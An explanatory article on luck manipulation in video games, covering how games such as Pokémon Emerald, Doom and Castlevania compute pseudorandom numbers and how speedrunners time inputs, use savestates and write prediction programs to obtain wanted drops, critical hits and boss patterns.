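# Manipulating a Game's Random Numbers Through Input Timing

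## How a game computes its random numbers

Random number manipulation, also called luck manipulation or RNG manipulation (from "random number generator"), means choosing a video game's inputs, or when to give them, to get the result the player wants from a supposedly random event. It works because most games have no real source of chance and compute their "random" numbers with a fixed rule. A player who knows the rule, or who tries enough different moments, can pick the result. Speedrunners do this to save time, and Pokémon players do it to get a creature with the qualities they want. Learning programs that train on such games can also come to rely on this regularity, usually without anyone intending it.

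In *Darkwing Duck*, a 1992 platform game for the Nintendo Entertainment System, enemies sometimes leave an item behind when they die, and which item appears looks like luck. TASVideos, a site that collects recorded playthroughs, has a *Darkwing Duck* page with a run by DreamYao, J.Y and aiqiyou. Apart from some settings, the file for such a run contains only button presses. Yet anyone who plays the file twice from power-on sees the same enemies die at the same moments and leave the same items. The site also shows the run playing on a real console.

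The item an enemy drops depends on four bytes of the game's memory. According to TASVideos, the game rotates the bits in those bytes on every frame, and alters some of them again just before an enemy drops something or a boss acts. If the player starts from the same point and presses the same buttons at the same times, the bytes will be the same when the enemy dies. Killing the enemy one frame later can produce a different item, because the bytes will have changed.

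### Frames, states and draws

A console game repeatedly reads the controller, updates the game world and draws the picture. Each pass through this loop is a **frame**. TASVideos' *Glossary of terms* puts the usual rate at about 60 frames a second, or about 50 on machines built for European (PAL) televisions. An **input** is whatever the player is pressing on a given frame.

A game is **deterministic** if its starting condition and inputs determine everything that happens afterwards. NESdev's *TAS*, a page for programmers of emulators (programs that imitate a console), describes determinism as the most important requirement for recording tool-assisted runs, which are input sequences built frame by frame and then played back. The emulator has to run identically every time it is given the same input. Real consoles mostly behave this way too.

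A game's **generator**, or pseudorandom number generator, produces its random-looking numbers. It is called "pseudo" because the numbers come from a rule. The generator holds one or more numbers, called its **state**, and the starting state is the **seed**. Each **advance** applies the rule once to replace the state with the next one. In a **draw**, the game takes a number from the generator to decide something, such as whether an attack hits. Games differ a good deal in when they advance their generators, which matters for anyone trying to time a button press.

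Games also differ in where they get the seed. Arseus explains in *Introduction and General Preparations*, a guide on the Pokémon site Smogon, that *Pokémon Emerald* always starts from seed 0, so it produces the same numbers in the same order every time it boots. *Ruby* and *Sapphire* take their seed from the cartridge's clock. According to TASVideos, if that clock has stopped working, the game uses midnight on 1 January 2000 instead and starts from the same seed at every boot.

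### The linear congruential formula

The third-generation Pokémon games (*Ruby*, *Sapphire*, *Emerald* and their relatives) use a very common kind of generator, the linear congruential generator. Its whole rule fits on one line:

next = (a × state + c) mod m

The game computes each new state by multiplying the current one by a fixed number a, adding a fixed number c, dividing by m and keeping only the remainder. In these games a is 0x41C64E6D, c is 0x6073 and m is 2^32. The prefix 0x marks a number in base sixteen, where each digit stands for four bits; in decimal, a is 1,103,515,245 and c is 24,691. The processor needs no separate step to take the remainder by 2^32, because a 32-bit register drops whatever overflows it.

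Forbidden Tempura's *What Is Going on Inside Their Head* traces the multiplier to the sample random function in the standard for the C programming language, and from there to Unix in the 1970s. The sample function adds 12,345. The developers at Game Freak wanted outputs over a range twice as large, wondered in a code comment whether they should also double the 12,345, did so, and then added one. The doubling was unnecessary, but the extra one was needed because a generator that starts from 0 and adds an even number would have produced only even states.

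Starting from seed 0, the first advance gives 0 × a + c = c, so the state becomes 0x00006073, or 24,691. For the second advance, 24,691 × 1,103,515,245 + 24,691 is 27,246,894,938,986, and dividing that by 2^32 leaves a remainder of 3,917,380,458, or 0xE97E7B6A. The third advance gives 0x52713895.

The game uses only the top 16 bits of each state, the first four of its eight base-sixteen digits, as the **output**. To turn an output into an event, the game usually divides it by some number and uses the remainder. For an attack's accuracy, according to TASVideos, it divides the output by 100, and the attack hits if the remainder is smaller than the attack's accuracy percentage. For an ordinary critical hit, it divides the output by 16, and the remainder must be 0.

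| Advance | State | Output | Output in decimal | Remainder by 100 | Remainder by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0x00006073 | 0x0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0xE97E7B6A | 0xE97E | 59,774 | 74 | 14 |
| 3 | 0x52713895 | 0x5271 | 21,105 | 5 | 1 |

An attack with 70 percent accuracy would therefore hit on the first and third of these outputs and miss on the second. Only the first would produce a critical hit. The remainders after dividing by 100 are not quite equally likely, because 65,536 (the number of possible outputs) is not a multiple of 100. Remainders from 0 to 35 each come up 656 times in 65,536 and the rest 655 times, so the "70 percent" attack hits about 70.02 percent of the time.

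Some events compare the output with a fixed number instead of taking a remainder. The Quick Claw, an item that sometimes lets its holder move first, activates if the output is below 0x3333, which is true for almost exactly one output in five.

### Why the game keeps only the top bits

The states in the table alternate between odd and even, and this pattern continues forever. Both a and c are odd, so an odd state always leads to an even one and vice versa. A game that flipped a coin by checking whether the raw state was even would always alternate between heads and tails.

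Other low bits have the same problem as the last bit. When m is a power of two, the lowest k bits of the state depend only on the lowest k bits of the previous state, so they act as a smaller generator that repeats every 2^k advances. For example, the last base-sixteen digit of the Pokémon state, starting from 0, runs 3, A, 5, 4, 7, E, 9, 8, B, 2, D, C, F, 6, 1, 0, and then repeats. If the game gave a critical hit for one value of that digit, a critical hit would be available exactly every sixteen advances, and an attentive player might well notice.

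The higher bits take longer to repeat. The digit that actually decides critical hits comes from bits 17 to 20, counting from the bottom, and its pattern repeats only after 2^20 advances (a little over a million), or nearly five hours at one advance per frame. Programmers who know about the flaw therefore throw away the bottom half of the bits. According to TASVideos, the odd-even alternation is a quick way to recognise this kind of generator in an unfamiliar game, if the player can see the state itself and not just the output.

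The lower half of a generator's state can look more random than the upper half. *Random Number Generators*, Fred's survey of the generators in real games, describes a different kind of formula that Capcom used in *Goof Troop* (1993). Its lower half looked more random, but the game returned the upper half. Capcom had switched halves by the time of *Mega Man X*, later that year. The corrected version passed 22 of the statistical tests in Fred's comparison, up from 17.

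### How long before the numbers repeat

A generator with a limited number of states must eventually return to one it has already had, and from then on it repeats the same sequence. The number of advances in one full cycle is its **period**. The Pokémon generator has the longest period a 32-bit state allows, passing through all 2^32 values (about 4.29 billion) before repeating.

The hardware determines how long that takes. gbadev's *Graphics Hardware Overview* gives the Game Boy Advance 280,896 processor cycles per frame, and Crowd Supply's *Questions about Game Bub's clock speed answered* gives the processor's speed as 16,777,216 (2^24) cycles a second, or about 59.73 frames a second. At one advance per frame, the full cycle lasts 256 × 280,896 = 71,909,376 seconds, or about 832 days. In practice it would be somewhat shorter, since the game advances the generator more often during battles.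 Players won't wait long enough to see the sequence repeat, and some results lie months away from the seed, too far to reach just by waiting.

A large state does not guarantee a long period. *Mega Man 5*, in Fred's survey, has a 32-bit state like *Emerald*, but its generator returns to its starting state after 32,767 updates.

### Generators that read from a table

Some games read their random numbers from a fixed list instead of calculating them. The best-known example is *Doom*, the 1993 shooter, whose code is public. id Software's *m_random.c* contains a table of 256 fixed numbers between 0 and 255 and an index that stores the game's current position in the table. Each draw adds one to the index, going back to 0 after 255, and returns the number at that position. The index is the entire state. After a reset to 0, the first four draws are always 8, 109, 220 and 222, and the period is 256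 draws.

The file has two such functions, one for events in the game world and one for everything else, each with its own index. Both are deterministic, although a programmer's comment above them reads "Which one is deterministic?" The DoomWiki article *Pseudorandom number generator* explains that the split keeps the machines in a multiplayer game in sync. The machines have to agree on every event, but players in different parts of a level hear different sounds, and the game randomly varies the pitch of those sounds. With a single index, the sounds alone would have put the machines out of sync.

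The numbers in the table are not evenly distributed. The number 1 is missing, while 145 appears five times. The table's numbers came from someone else's linear congruential generator, so *Doom* in effect replays a short stretch of that generator's output. None of this harmed the game, and the resets turned out to be useful for demos (recorded games). *Doom* stores a demo as four bytes of player commands per step, at 35 steps a second, and the DoomWiki article *Demo* notes that "random" damage comes out the same at every playback.

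Other games take their numbers from something that wasn't designed to generate random numbers. TASVideos calls this "fake RNG" and gives the game's timer and the exact position of an object as typical sources. Fred's survey describes another case, *Castlevania II*, which fills the time left after each frame's work by repeatedly adding a frame counter to the state, up to roughly 2,000 times. The number of additions depends on how busy the frame was, so the result is very hard to predict. But the same inputs on the same machine still produce the same frames, and so the same number of additions.

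### Looking random, being unpredictable, being undetermined

People use the word "random" for three different properties, and a good deal of confusion about manipulation comes from running them together.

Whether numbers look random depends only on the numbers themselves, and statistical tests can check it. The generators in old games mostly do badly on these tests, partly because the rest of the game also had to run within a sixtieth of a second. Sometimes the flaw affects play. Fred found that one rare item in *Mega Man Battle Network* requires an even number followed immediately by a number that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 16. The game's generator never produces that pair, even though its sequence repeats only after 2.8 billion numbers.

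Whether a game's random numbers are predictable depends on what the player knows. *Emerald*'s numbers look random to a casual player, but a reader of Arseus's guide, which comes with spreadsheets of the first 100,000 results, can look them up in advance. Numbers with better statistical properties would be just as predictable, because the guide's method needs only the rule and the seed. Developers can prevent this by choosing a rule that nobody can run backwards from its outputs in any practical amount of time, and starting it from a seed that nobody can guess. Programmers call such generators cryptographically secure. Bulbapedia's *Pseudorandom number generation* lists them in Pokémon games from *Let's Go, Pikachu!* and *Let's Go, Eevee!* onwards, and says that players cannot manipulate their results.

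*Being undetermined* is a much stronger condition. It means that nothing that has already happened in the machine determines the result. No formula can meet this condition, not even a cryptographically secure generator, because the same state always gives the same numbers. To get an undetermined result, the machine has to measure something outside the program, such as electrical noise in a circuit.

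*Emerald* has a case that falls between the last two properties. When a new player finishes typing a name, the game reads a fast-running timer that started when the naming screen opened, and uses the value as both the player's visible ID number and a new seed. TASVideos calls this timer unpredictable, which is true for a person playing on the handheld, but it stops on the same value every time a deterministic emulator plays back the same recording.

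## How the timing of a button press changes a random result

A button press can change a random result only if it changes the number that the game draws. How it does that depends on what makes the random number generator advance, which varies widely between games, so a delay that reliably changes an item drop in one game has no effect in another.

### Generators that advance every frame

The third-generation Pokémon games advance their generator whether or not the player does anything. According to TASVideos, it advances once per frame outside battle and in menus, and twice per frame while the battlefield is on screen. On a frame when the game checks for a critical hit, the generator advances a third time, and that third output decides the check.

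The player's press starts the attack without affecting the generator. The check happens a fixed number of frames later, during the messages and animations. If the player waits one extra frame in the menu, the generator advances once more before the check, so the check uses the next number in the sequence.

To keep the numbers small, suppose that without any wait, the generator is at seed 0 when the frame of the check begins. The check then uses the third output of the sequence.

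| Extra frames in the menu | Advance used | Output in decimal | Remainder by 16 | Critical hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 21,105 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 4 | 12,720 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 36,418 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 6 | 58,060 | 12 | no |
| 4 | 7 | 44,997 | 5 | no |

Waiting one frame produces the critical hit, but waiting two does not. The **window** is the number of consecutive frames on which a press gives the wanted result. Here it is one frame, or about 17 milliseconds.

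The same wait also delays the other draws in the attack. The game checks accuracy just before the message announcing the attack, checks for a critical hit a few frames after it, and picks the exact damage three frames later. A frame that would give a critical hit may therefore also make the attack miss. This is why TASVideos recommends setting the text to medium speed. On the fast setting, many messages advance without a button press, so the player cannot add a delay between draws.

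Item drops work the same way in *Castlevania: Symphony of the Night* (1997). An enemy called the Black Panther has roughly a 1 in 300 chance of dropping a powerful sword, the Masamune. Castlevania Speedrunning's *SOTN/RNG Manipulation* explains that the Sega Saturn version resets the relevant generator to the same value whenever the player loads a save file. The generator then advances every frame, so the drop depends on how many frames pass between loading the file and killing the panther. A player who always takes the same route from a nearby save room and kills the panther on the right frame always gets the sword.

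A player who is one frame off gets a $50 bag instead, and a critical hit on the panther means the player was two frames off. The route also kills a smaller enemy on the way, which creates two winning frames, four frames apart, instead of one. The wiki suggests this may be because critical hits on the smaller enemy also use up random numbers.

An enemy's behaviour can depend on timing in the same way. In *Super Metroid*, the boss Ridley, at the end of the opening area, has three attacks, the worst of which is a ram that is nearly impossible to dodge. *Extensive introduction into 3 advanced abstract RNG-manipulation methodologies for various games*, a guide on speedrun.com, explains that Ridley's sequence of attacks depends only on the generator's value when the player enters the room. Nothing the player does inside the room changes the sequence until the first ram, so the player has to enter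 on the right frame to get a favourable one. The guide reports that, among all the plausible arrival frames, four in a row give good sequences.

### Generators that advance only when the game needs a number

In *Castlevania: Dawn of Sorrow* (2005), by contrast, the generator advances only when some part of the game uses a random number, so standing still for ten seconds usually changes nothing. In the TASVideos forum thread *How exactly does Luck Manipulation work?*, Patashu compares this kind of generator to a stream. The player looks ahead at the upcoming numbers, picks one that would give the wanted result, and uses up the numbers before it.

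A player can use up random numbers with actions that draw one and otherwise do little. When the main character, Soma, grunts, the game draws a number to choose the sound. A tool-assisted run on TASVideos that collects every "soul" in the game (a power that an enemy sometimes leaves behind) relies on this technique throughout. Its normal way of moving draws no numbers, so the run adds weapon swings to advance the generator when necessary. A backdash cut off after one frame advances the generator as far as two swings. Breaking a candleholder or killing an enemy advances it as far as about 30 swings, although some long death animations advance it by as much as 200 to 250.

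Suppose the number that would make an enemy leave its soul lies some way ahead in the sequence. The player uses up the numbers before it by swinging, backdashing or breaking candles on the way to the enemy, so that the kill draws exactly that number. The difficulty is that the player can overshoot, and the next suitable number may be far off. In the run, the enemy Draghignazzo left its soul on a very early number and then, by the author's rough estimate, not for another 250. The author killed the previous Draghignazzo just before leaving the room, which stopped its death animation from using up too many numbers.

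The author used the same method on the run's first boss, Flying Armor. When the player enters the room, the game randomly picks which direction the boss moves first. To make it swoop down, the author had to get the generator to the right point in its sequence before going through the door.

Players have measured how many random numbers harmless actions use in *Aria of Sorrow*, an earlier game in the series. According to Castlevania Speedrunning's *AoS/RNG call data*, swinging most weapons uses one number if Soma stays silent and two if he grunts. A full backdash on flat ground uses six, because it raises three puffs of dust that use two each. Players of the dungeon game *NetHack* do something similar with actions that take no game time.

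It also helps if the sequence always begins in the same place. *Aria of Sorrow* resets its generator to the same value whenever the player starts a new game or loads a file. The role-playing game *Golden Sun* behaves predictably after a hard reset, and *guaranteed to be random* (2013) explains how to use this to guarantee an item. The player resets, gets into a battle with the right enemy, and has the whole party use attacks that hit every target, so that the enemies never get a turn. The item drops if the right kind of finishing move makes the enemy's death use the 31st random number since the reset.

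Standing still can also advance the generator, though. In *PRNG in X-Men 2*, velpachallenger explains that the generator in *X-Men 2: Clone Wars* advances only when used, but the characters' idle animations use it. One room in *Dawn of Sorrow* contains creatures called Fish Heads, each of which draws a number every frame. The generator advances rapidly there, as if on its own, and the run's author mostly resorted to random input.

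### Generators that read the processor's clock

In the first two generations of Pokémon games, a button press with no visible effect can change what happens next. The Game Boy has a counter called the divider register, which goes up by one every 256 processor cycles, or 16,384 times a second, and returns to 0 after 255. According to a disassembly of *Pokémon Crystal* on diyhpl.us, the game keeps two numbers, and each time it needs a random result, it adds the counter's value to one of them and subtracts it from the other. It does the same at every screen refresh.

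A button press changes these numbers by changing how much work the processor does. When the player holds a button, the game's code follows a slightly different path, which takes a slightly different number of cycles, so the game reads the counter a little earlier or later. If that difference moves the reading across a tick, the game subtracts, say, 100 instead of 99, and the second number ends up one lower. Because both numbers are running totals, every later result starts from that altered value.

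Waiting a whole frame has a larger effect. The counter ticks about 274 times per frame, so it wraps around once and ends up about 18 higher. But someone making a tool-assisted run does not have to wait. Patashu describes manipulating these games by trying different buttons, all without visible effect, until the wanted result turns up, which adds no time. This fails in *Ruby*, *Sapphire* and *Emerald*, where holding such a button leaves the generator unchanged.

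Such a generator is still deterministic because the counter starts from a fixed value at boot, according to Glitch City Wiki's *Luck manipulation (Generation I)*. But an emulator has to copy the hardware's timing very closely to reproduce the same results. Small timing differences can make a recorded run go wrong on a different emulator or on a console, according to Glitch City Wiki's *Luck manipulation*.

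Reading the screen position has a similar effect. In *Dragon View*, a 1994 game in Fred's survey, the generator adds the screen position the console is drawing at that instant. This position changes thousands of times within a frame.

### Seeds that come from a clock or a menu

When a game seeds its generator from the time, the press that matters can come before play begins. TASVideos documents a program called MARIO.EXE that seeds its generator from the computer's clock just before showing the title screen. The clock value counts whole seconds, so any two starts within the same second give the same seed. The program keeps only the lowest 16 bits of the value, so there are 65,536 possible seeds, which repeat after a little over 18 hours.

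*Ruby* and *Sapphire* have the same limitation. Their clock-based seed fills only the lower 16 bits of the 32-bit state, so a game can start in only 65,536 of the 4.29 billion possible states.

A menu can take the place of the clock. In *Emerald*, the time spent on the naming screen becomes a new seed. In a backgammon game on TASVideos, the generator starts in one of 32 sequences and advances one number per frame while the title screen is showing. It stops when the player leaves the title screen, so that one press determines every dice roll of the coming game, which takes at least 17 rolls to complete.

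### Events with no generator behind them

Some events only look random. According to TASVideos, *Super Mario Bros. 2* has no random number generator. A timer repeatedly counts frames from 0 to 255, and everything that seems to vary depends on it. The boss Birdo spits its eggs only once per cycle, or about every 4.3 seconds. A runner who reaches Birdo ten frames sooner therefore gains nothing unless that is early enough to catch the previous egg.

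Patashu's post says this timer starts when the player turns the game on, but the TASVideos page says it resets to 0 before each level. The TASVideos page is probably more reliable because it gives the timer's address in memory. If it is right, a delay in one level cannot affect the timer in the next.

Players can only hurt Phantoon, a boss in *Super Metroid*, while its eye is open, so they want the eye to open quickly. For the first round, according to TASVideos, the game halves a frame counter and keeps the last two binary digits, which gives a number from 0 to 3 that changes every two frames. A 1 opens the eye after 60 frames, a 2 after 360, and a 0 or 3 after 720 frames, or 12 seconds. Later rounds use the last three binary digits of the random number generator's state instead. Of the eight possible values, two give the short wait, three the middle one and three the long one. The short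 wait therefore has a one in four chance in every round, but the player has to time the first round against the counter and later rounds against the generator.

A game can base a result on the player's position instead of a timer. In the original *Castlevania*, flying enemies called Medusa Heads appear at a height that depends on the player's own height. Since this involves no number that changes from frame to frame, a player who has noticed the connection can use it at any time.

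### Games that mix these arrangements

*Symphony of the Night* has two random number generators, which players call Nice and Evil. The Evil one determines item drops and advances every frame, whatever the player does. The Nice one advances only when an event uses it. Castlevania Speedrunning's *SOTN/RNG* lists the jumps of enemies called Flea Men and Dracula's teleports in the opening fight among its uses. Medusa Heads use both generators. A player therefore has to think about frames to get a particular drop, but count events to get a particular jump.

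A tool-assisted Pokémon run on TASVideos exploits a similar split. One generator determines whether a wild Pokémon appears, and another determines nearly everything else, including which Pokémon it is. Turning on the spot, one frame in each direction, advances the encounter generator very quickly. Turning does not count as walking, so it does not use up a Repel, the item that keeps wild Pokémon away for a limited number of steps. The player can therefore spin while a Repel is active to set up a later encounter.

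Other games have one generator that changes when it advances. A poster in Patashu's thread reports that in *Final Fantasy* the generator runs constantly while the player gives orders to the party, but after the last order it advances only when the game uses it. According to Glitch City Wiki's *Luck manipulation (Generation III)*, the generator in the third-generation Pokémon games stops advancing every frame during battles in a special area called the Battle Frontier, and advances only when the game calculates damage or chooses the opponent's move.

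*ActRaiser*'s generator advances only when the game requests a number, but Fred found that changing rooms writes the frame counter into part of the generator's state. Fred's article describes a boss that acted differently on each attempt, even though the game had made the same number of draws every time. The boss's behavior varied because the state depended on how long the console had been on when the player changed rooms.

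### The moment of the draw

The player has to know both how the generator advances and when the game takes a number from it. The standard example is the Quick Claw in Pokémon. A player whose slower Pokémon holds one waits a few frames at the battle menu before choosing an attack, then tries again with a different wait. The Pokémon never moves first, no matter how long the player waits.

In *Ruby*, *Sapphire* and *Emerald*, the game draws the Quick Claw's random number just before the menu appears, stores it, and reads it when the player chooses a move. The generator keeps advancing while the menu is open, so waiting there changes the accuracy and damage of the coming attack but not whether the Quick Claw activates. To change that, the player has to delay something earlier, such as dismissing the last message of the previous turn.

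According to a post in Smogon's *All Gens Past Gens Research Thread*, based on a reconstruction of *Emerald*'s source code, the game draws a new number when the battle starts, right before the first turn, and at the end of every turn. The whole battlefield shares this number, so when a player has two Pokémon out and both hold a Quick Claw, the item works for both or for neither.

In the second generation, the game draws the random number for the same item only when the player selects the attack, so an input at the menu can still change the result. A player who used the same timing in *Emerald* as in *Crystal* would be too late.

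Catching a Pokémon also depends on a random draw. In the third generation, the game decides the outcome, including how many times the ball will shake, right after the message that the player has used a ball, so button presses during the shaking can't affect it.

When a delay seems to do nothing, TASVideos advises working backwards through the recording to find the last point where an input still changes the result. There may be no such point, because no random number can change an enemy's action if its code allows only one in that situation, or raise an attack's damage above its maximum.

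### What counts as manipulation

Players disagree about what counts as manipulation. On the TASVideos forum, adelikat started a long argument by complaining in *The Heavy Luck Manipulation tag, and general misconceptions* that people were labelling runs wrongly. For adelikat, manipulation pretty much has to involve a random number generator. A run that wins by corrupting the game's memory may look very lucky, but no random event has gone the player's way.

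That rule is a little too narrow because it leaves out Birdo's eggs. A better definition of manipulation is choosing inputs, or their timing, to get the wanted result from an event whose cause an ordinary player cannot see. The same choices must also work again from the same starting state.

Resetting until lucky is not manipulation under this definition. Someone who wants the Masamune and keeps reloading and killing the panther needs 208 attempts for an even chance at odds of 1 in 300. The attempts differ only because the player's timing varies, and the player learns nothing from a success that would help to repeat it. A reset can still be part of a manipulation if it is an input with a known result. One poster in the forum argument recalls that in *The Tower of Druaga* the player always starts the first floor in the same place, but that resetting once at the title screen leads to a different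 fixed place.

Choosing a known map seed is harder to classify. Many games build their levels from a seed and let the player type one in, so a known map is openly available as a setting. If a game instead seeds its generator from the time spent on the menu, a player could get the same map by pressing start on a particular frame, and that would be manipulation. Ngo and Williams note in *Entropy Lost* that *Dr. Mario* has only 32,767 different puzzles per difficulty level, few enough for a printed catalogue. Picking a puzzle from the catalogue would not be manipulation unless the player then timed a press to reach it.

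A player can manipulate a random result by delaying a press without knowing the formula. In *Darkwing Duck*, a player can go back to the same point, kill the enemy one frame later each time and keep the attempt with the best item. The player doesn't know what the four bytes in memory contain, only which delay gives that item, and that is enough to do it again. Most manipulation in tool-assisted runs starts as a search among delays.

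The least settled part of the definition is what an ordinary player can see. In the forum argument, scrimpeh did not count the Medusa Heads, because the connection between the player's height and theirs is plain once someone points it out. Another member, feos, replied that a position can be a source of randomness like any other, and that an enemy whose behavior depends directly on it is just using a very simple generator. Scrimpeh then raised an enemy that acts on whether the player's horizontal position is odd or even. Scrimpeh would not call exploiting this manipulation, because someone stepping through the game frame by frame would quickly find the rule, though nobody playing at normal speed would ever notice it. It counts under the definition here, because exploiting it requires knowing something that the screen does not show.

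## Searching for a wanted result in a tool-assisted run

In a tool-assisted run, the player can redo any part as often as necessary. This makes even unlikely results attainable, because the player can press a button on one frame, see what happens, then go back and try the next frame. To go back, the player loads a **savestate**, a stored copy of the whole emulated machine from which play resumes exactly. The copy includes the generator's state, so loading it also puts the random numbers back where they were.

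### The basic loop

The search usually goes like this:

1. Play to a point shortly before the event and make a savestate.
2. Give the input that triggers the event, such as the shot that kills an enemy, and step forward one frame at a time until the result appears.
3. If the result is wrong, load the savestate and record over the failed attempt.
4. Let one frame pass, or change some other input, and trigger the event again.
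5. When the result is right, make a new savestate and carry on from there.

The author has to change something between attempts, because the same inputs from the same savestate always give the same result. The savestate also has to come before the game draws the random number. In *Emerald*, a savestate made at the battle menu is too late to change the Quick Claw result, since the game has already drawn that number.

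In *Question on luck manipulation*, Flack asked the TASVideos forum whether players really manipulated luck by trial and error. They mostly did, and one member, nesrocks, explained that the result normally depends on the frame on which the event starts, so players try one frame after another until they get the result they want. If that takes too long, they keep going until they see a pattern in which frames work. Another member said players could avoid battles in the role-playing game *Dragon Warrior* without a special route, by adding tiny delays between steps until no battle came.

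Players call each reload a re-record, and TASVideos lists the number for every run. *Submission #10733* (styng, 2026) is a run of the PC game *Sonic Mania* that lasts 27 minutes and 23 seconds and took 26,499 re-records, about one for every four frames. Its notes list luck and enemy positions among the things the run manipulates. The count covers corrections of every kind, and many of the reloads probably went into movement and glitches. According to the notes, the recording can go out of step if the game is built from an older copy of its engine.

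### What a result costs

The author may need many tries to find a wanted result, but viewers never see them. Any frames the run spends waiting for that result stay in the finished recording.

If a press on any given frame succeeds with chance p, the author needs 1/p tries on average. The first try involves no waiting and each later one adds a frame, so the average wait is 1/p − 1 frames.

| Wanted result | Chance per frame | Average tries | Average wait in frames | Wait in seconds |
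|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical hit in *Emerald* | 1 in 16 | 16 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Large gas tank in *Darkwing Duck* | 12 in 256 | about 21 | about 20 | 0.34 |
| Masamune in *Symphony of the Night* | 1 in 300 | 300 | 299 | 5 |
| Three 1 in 16 events at once | 1 in 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,095 | 68 |

These are averages over many starting points. From a given savestate, the wait is fixed and can be zero or much longer than the average. The chance that a 1 in 16 event requires waiting at least n frames is (15/16)^n, so about one starting point in ten needs 36 frames or more.

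The author can therefore find out how long the wait is before deciding whether to accept it. Waiting makes sense if it takes fewer frames than the result saves. A critical hit that shortens a battle by two seconds is worth a wait of 15 frames but not 150. Some waits lose no time because the next obstacle runs on a fixed cycle, like Birdo's eggs in *Super Mario Bros. 2*, and the player would have had to wait for it anyway.

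The formula also assumes that waiting is the only way to change the draw. In the early Pokémon games, holding a button that has no visible effect can also change it. The author still needs about 1/p tries but may lose no frames.

### Changing something earlier instead of waiting

In *Darkwing Duck*, each frame of delay can change what an enemy drops. One possible drop is gas, the ammunition for the hero's special weapons. The forum member AnS, who worked out how the game picks the drop, explains in TASVideos' thread on the game that it adds two bytes of memory and drops nothing if the sum is below 127. Otherwise it uses the lowest five bits of the sum, a number from 0 to 31, to look up the item in a 32-entry table. Three of those entries are large gas tanks, and each entry corresponds to about four of the 256 possible sums, so the chance of a large tank is 12 in 256. Another TASVideos poster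 lists the twelve sums that produce one, which range from 130 to 239.

While making a run of the game, Randil improved the first level by 18 frames and then needed a large gas tank from the second enemy on the next level. The best attempt in about two hours lost 11 frames, leaving only 7 of the 18. Randil went back to the older, slower version of the first level, which had led to better luck later on.

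The formula gives an average wait of about 20 frames for this item, so Randil's 11 was a fairly good result. The mistake was to look for the item only by waiting.

AnS first thought only pausing would help, but corrected this a day later. Killing any enemy changes one of the two bytes, so the player can change a later drop by killing an earlier enemy slightly sooner or later, or by leaving it alive. This often takes no extra time. AnS suggested using enemies whose own items the player couldn't collect anyway, such as those that would fall onto spikes. AnS tried this and got the gas tank from the second enemy, losing one frame. Randil returned to the faster first level, redid the second, and was 38 frames ahead of the old run.

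According to AnS, the height of the player's earlier jumps has no effect on the numbers, but the frame on which a shooting enemy appears does, because such enemies draw numbers for their own decisions when they appear or turn around. The player doesn't need to track these effects in detail. A few arbitrary changes to earlier play are usually enough, because each gives another 12 in 256 chance of the drop.

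A result also may not be worth the delay if the player doesn't need it. Randil spent about five frames waiting for gas in the first level, and two levels later had around 40 more units of gas than the older run had at that point. AnS asked whether those frames were wasted. Randil thought they weren't, because killing the first boss as fast as possible took at least 15 units and there were no earlier enemies to use for changing the drops.

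### Splitting events apart

Waiting for several wanted results at once quickly becomes impractical, as the last row of the table shows. If one delay has to produce three results, each with a 1 in 16 chance, the author needs about 4,096 tries and the run loses more than a minute.

TASVideos recommends dividing such a sequence wherever the game accepts an input between the events. The author gets the first event right, makes a savestate, and searches for the next event from there. Each of the three events takes about 16 tries, for a total of about 48. The average wait falls to 3 × 15 = 45 frames, or three quarters of a second.

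This only works if an input between the events can change the next draw, as it can in the Pokémon games with the text at medium speed. If the game makes all three draws on one frame, the author faces odds of 1 in 4,096 and has to look for a way to change the state before that frame.

### Computing the right frame in advance

Trial and error doesn't require knowing how the generator works. But an emulator lets the author read the game's memory, and an author who knows the generator's state and rule can compute the coming results without playing through them.

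The player first has to find the game's random number generator. TASVideos advises watching memory for values that change when something random happens and noting which actions change them. If firing a certain weapon changes the value, the player can fire it to get a different result. The site's *Darkwing Duck* page includes a short script that can display the game's four random bytes on screen during play. To predict results, the player also has to read the game's code to learn how it computes the generator's next state and what each event requires.

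Acmlm did this for *Dragon Warrior*, the role-playing game from Flack's question. Acmlm (2004), in *Submission #440*, finished the game in 24 minutes and 3 seconds, after 2,164 re-records. Acmlm's second run, about a week later, was four and a half minutes shorter. Much of the difference came from the fight with the final boss, the Dragonlord, where Acmlm now had enough magic to attack the boss's second form mostly with Hurt, a spell that did far more damage than ordinary blows.

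Acmlm explains in *#453* that Hurt has a 1 in 16 chance of working on the Dragonlord and a 1 in 8 chance of doing its maximum damage of 12. The run also kept the boss asleep, and a sleeping monster has a 1 in 3 chance of waking up. If these chances are independent, the chance that everything goes right on a given frame is 1/16 × 1/8 × 2/3, or 1 in 192. The formula then gives an average wait of 191 frames, about 3.2 seconds, which fits the waits of roughly 3 seconds that Acmlm reports. Damage of 10 or 11 was also acceptable. If every amount from 5 to 12 is equally likely, that raises the chance to 1 in 64 and cuts the average wait to about a second.

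Acmlm first searched by hand and wasted about 1,000 re-records in one night. Acmlm then used the emulator's debugger to find the routine that produced the random numbers. It did a simple calculation on two bytes and used one of them as the result. Acmlm wrote a small program that took the two bytes' values when the player selected Hurt, repeated the calculation, and listed the frames on which the spell would work. In Acmlm's sample of the output, waiting until frame 44 gave 5 points of damage, frame 67 gave 8, frame 118 gave 9, and frame 142 gave 10. Frame 123 also gave 9, but the Dragonlord would wake up.

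During a battle, the game's generator advances once per frame while the game waits for a command and again when the game calculates the damage, but not while the text scrolls. This made the prediction possible because the author could count exactly how many advances lay between the current frame and the draw.

### Planning a whole fight

The runner still has to choose a frame from the list. Attacking on frame 142 instead of frame 44 doubles the damage but adds a wait of 98 frames, about 1.6 seconds. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many more attacks the fight will need and how long the waits before them will be.

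If each event could only succeed or fail, and the generator advanced at the same rate whatever the player did, the author could take the first successful frame every time. Finishing one event early would never remove an option, because the author could still wait before the next. This doesn't hold when attacks do different amounts of damage, because the earliest acceptable hit may leave the boss with just enough health to survive one more turn.

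Acmlm (2010), in *Submission #2590*, returned to the game with a run of 17 minutes and 47 seconds. This time a program tried combinations of delays for the whole last battle. Acmlm's first attempt at the same strategy chose the hits one by one and was 10 seconds slower. The run took 1,614 re-records, fewer than the 2004 run, which was six minutes longer, because attempts inside a simulation don't count as re-records.

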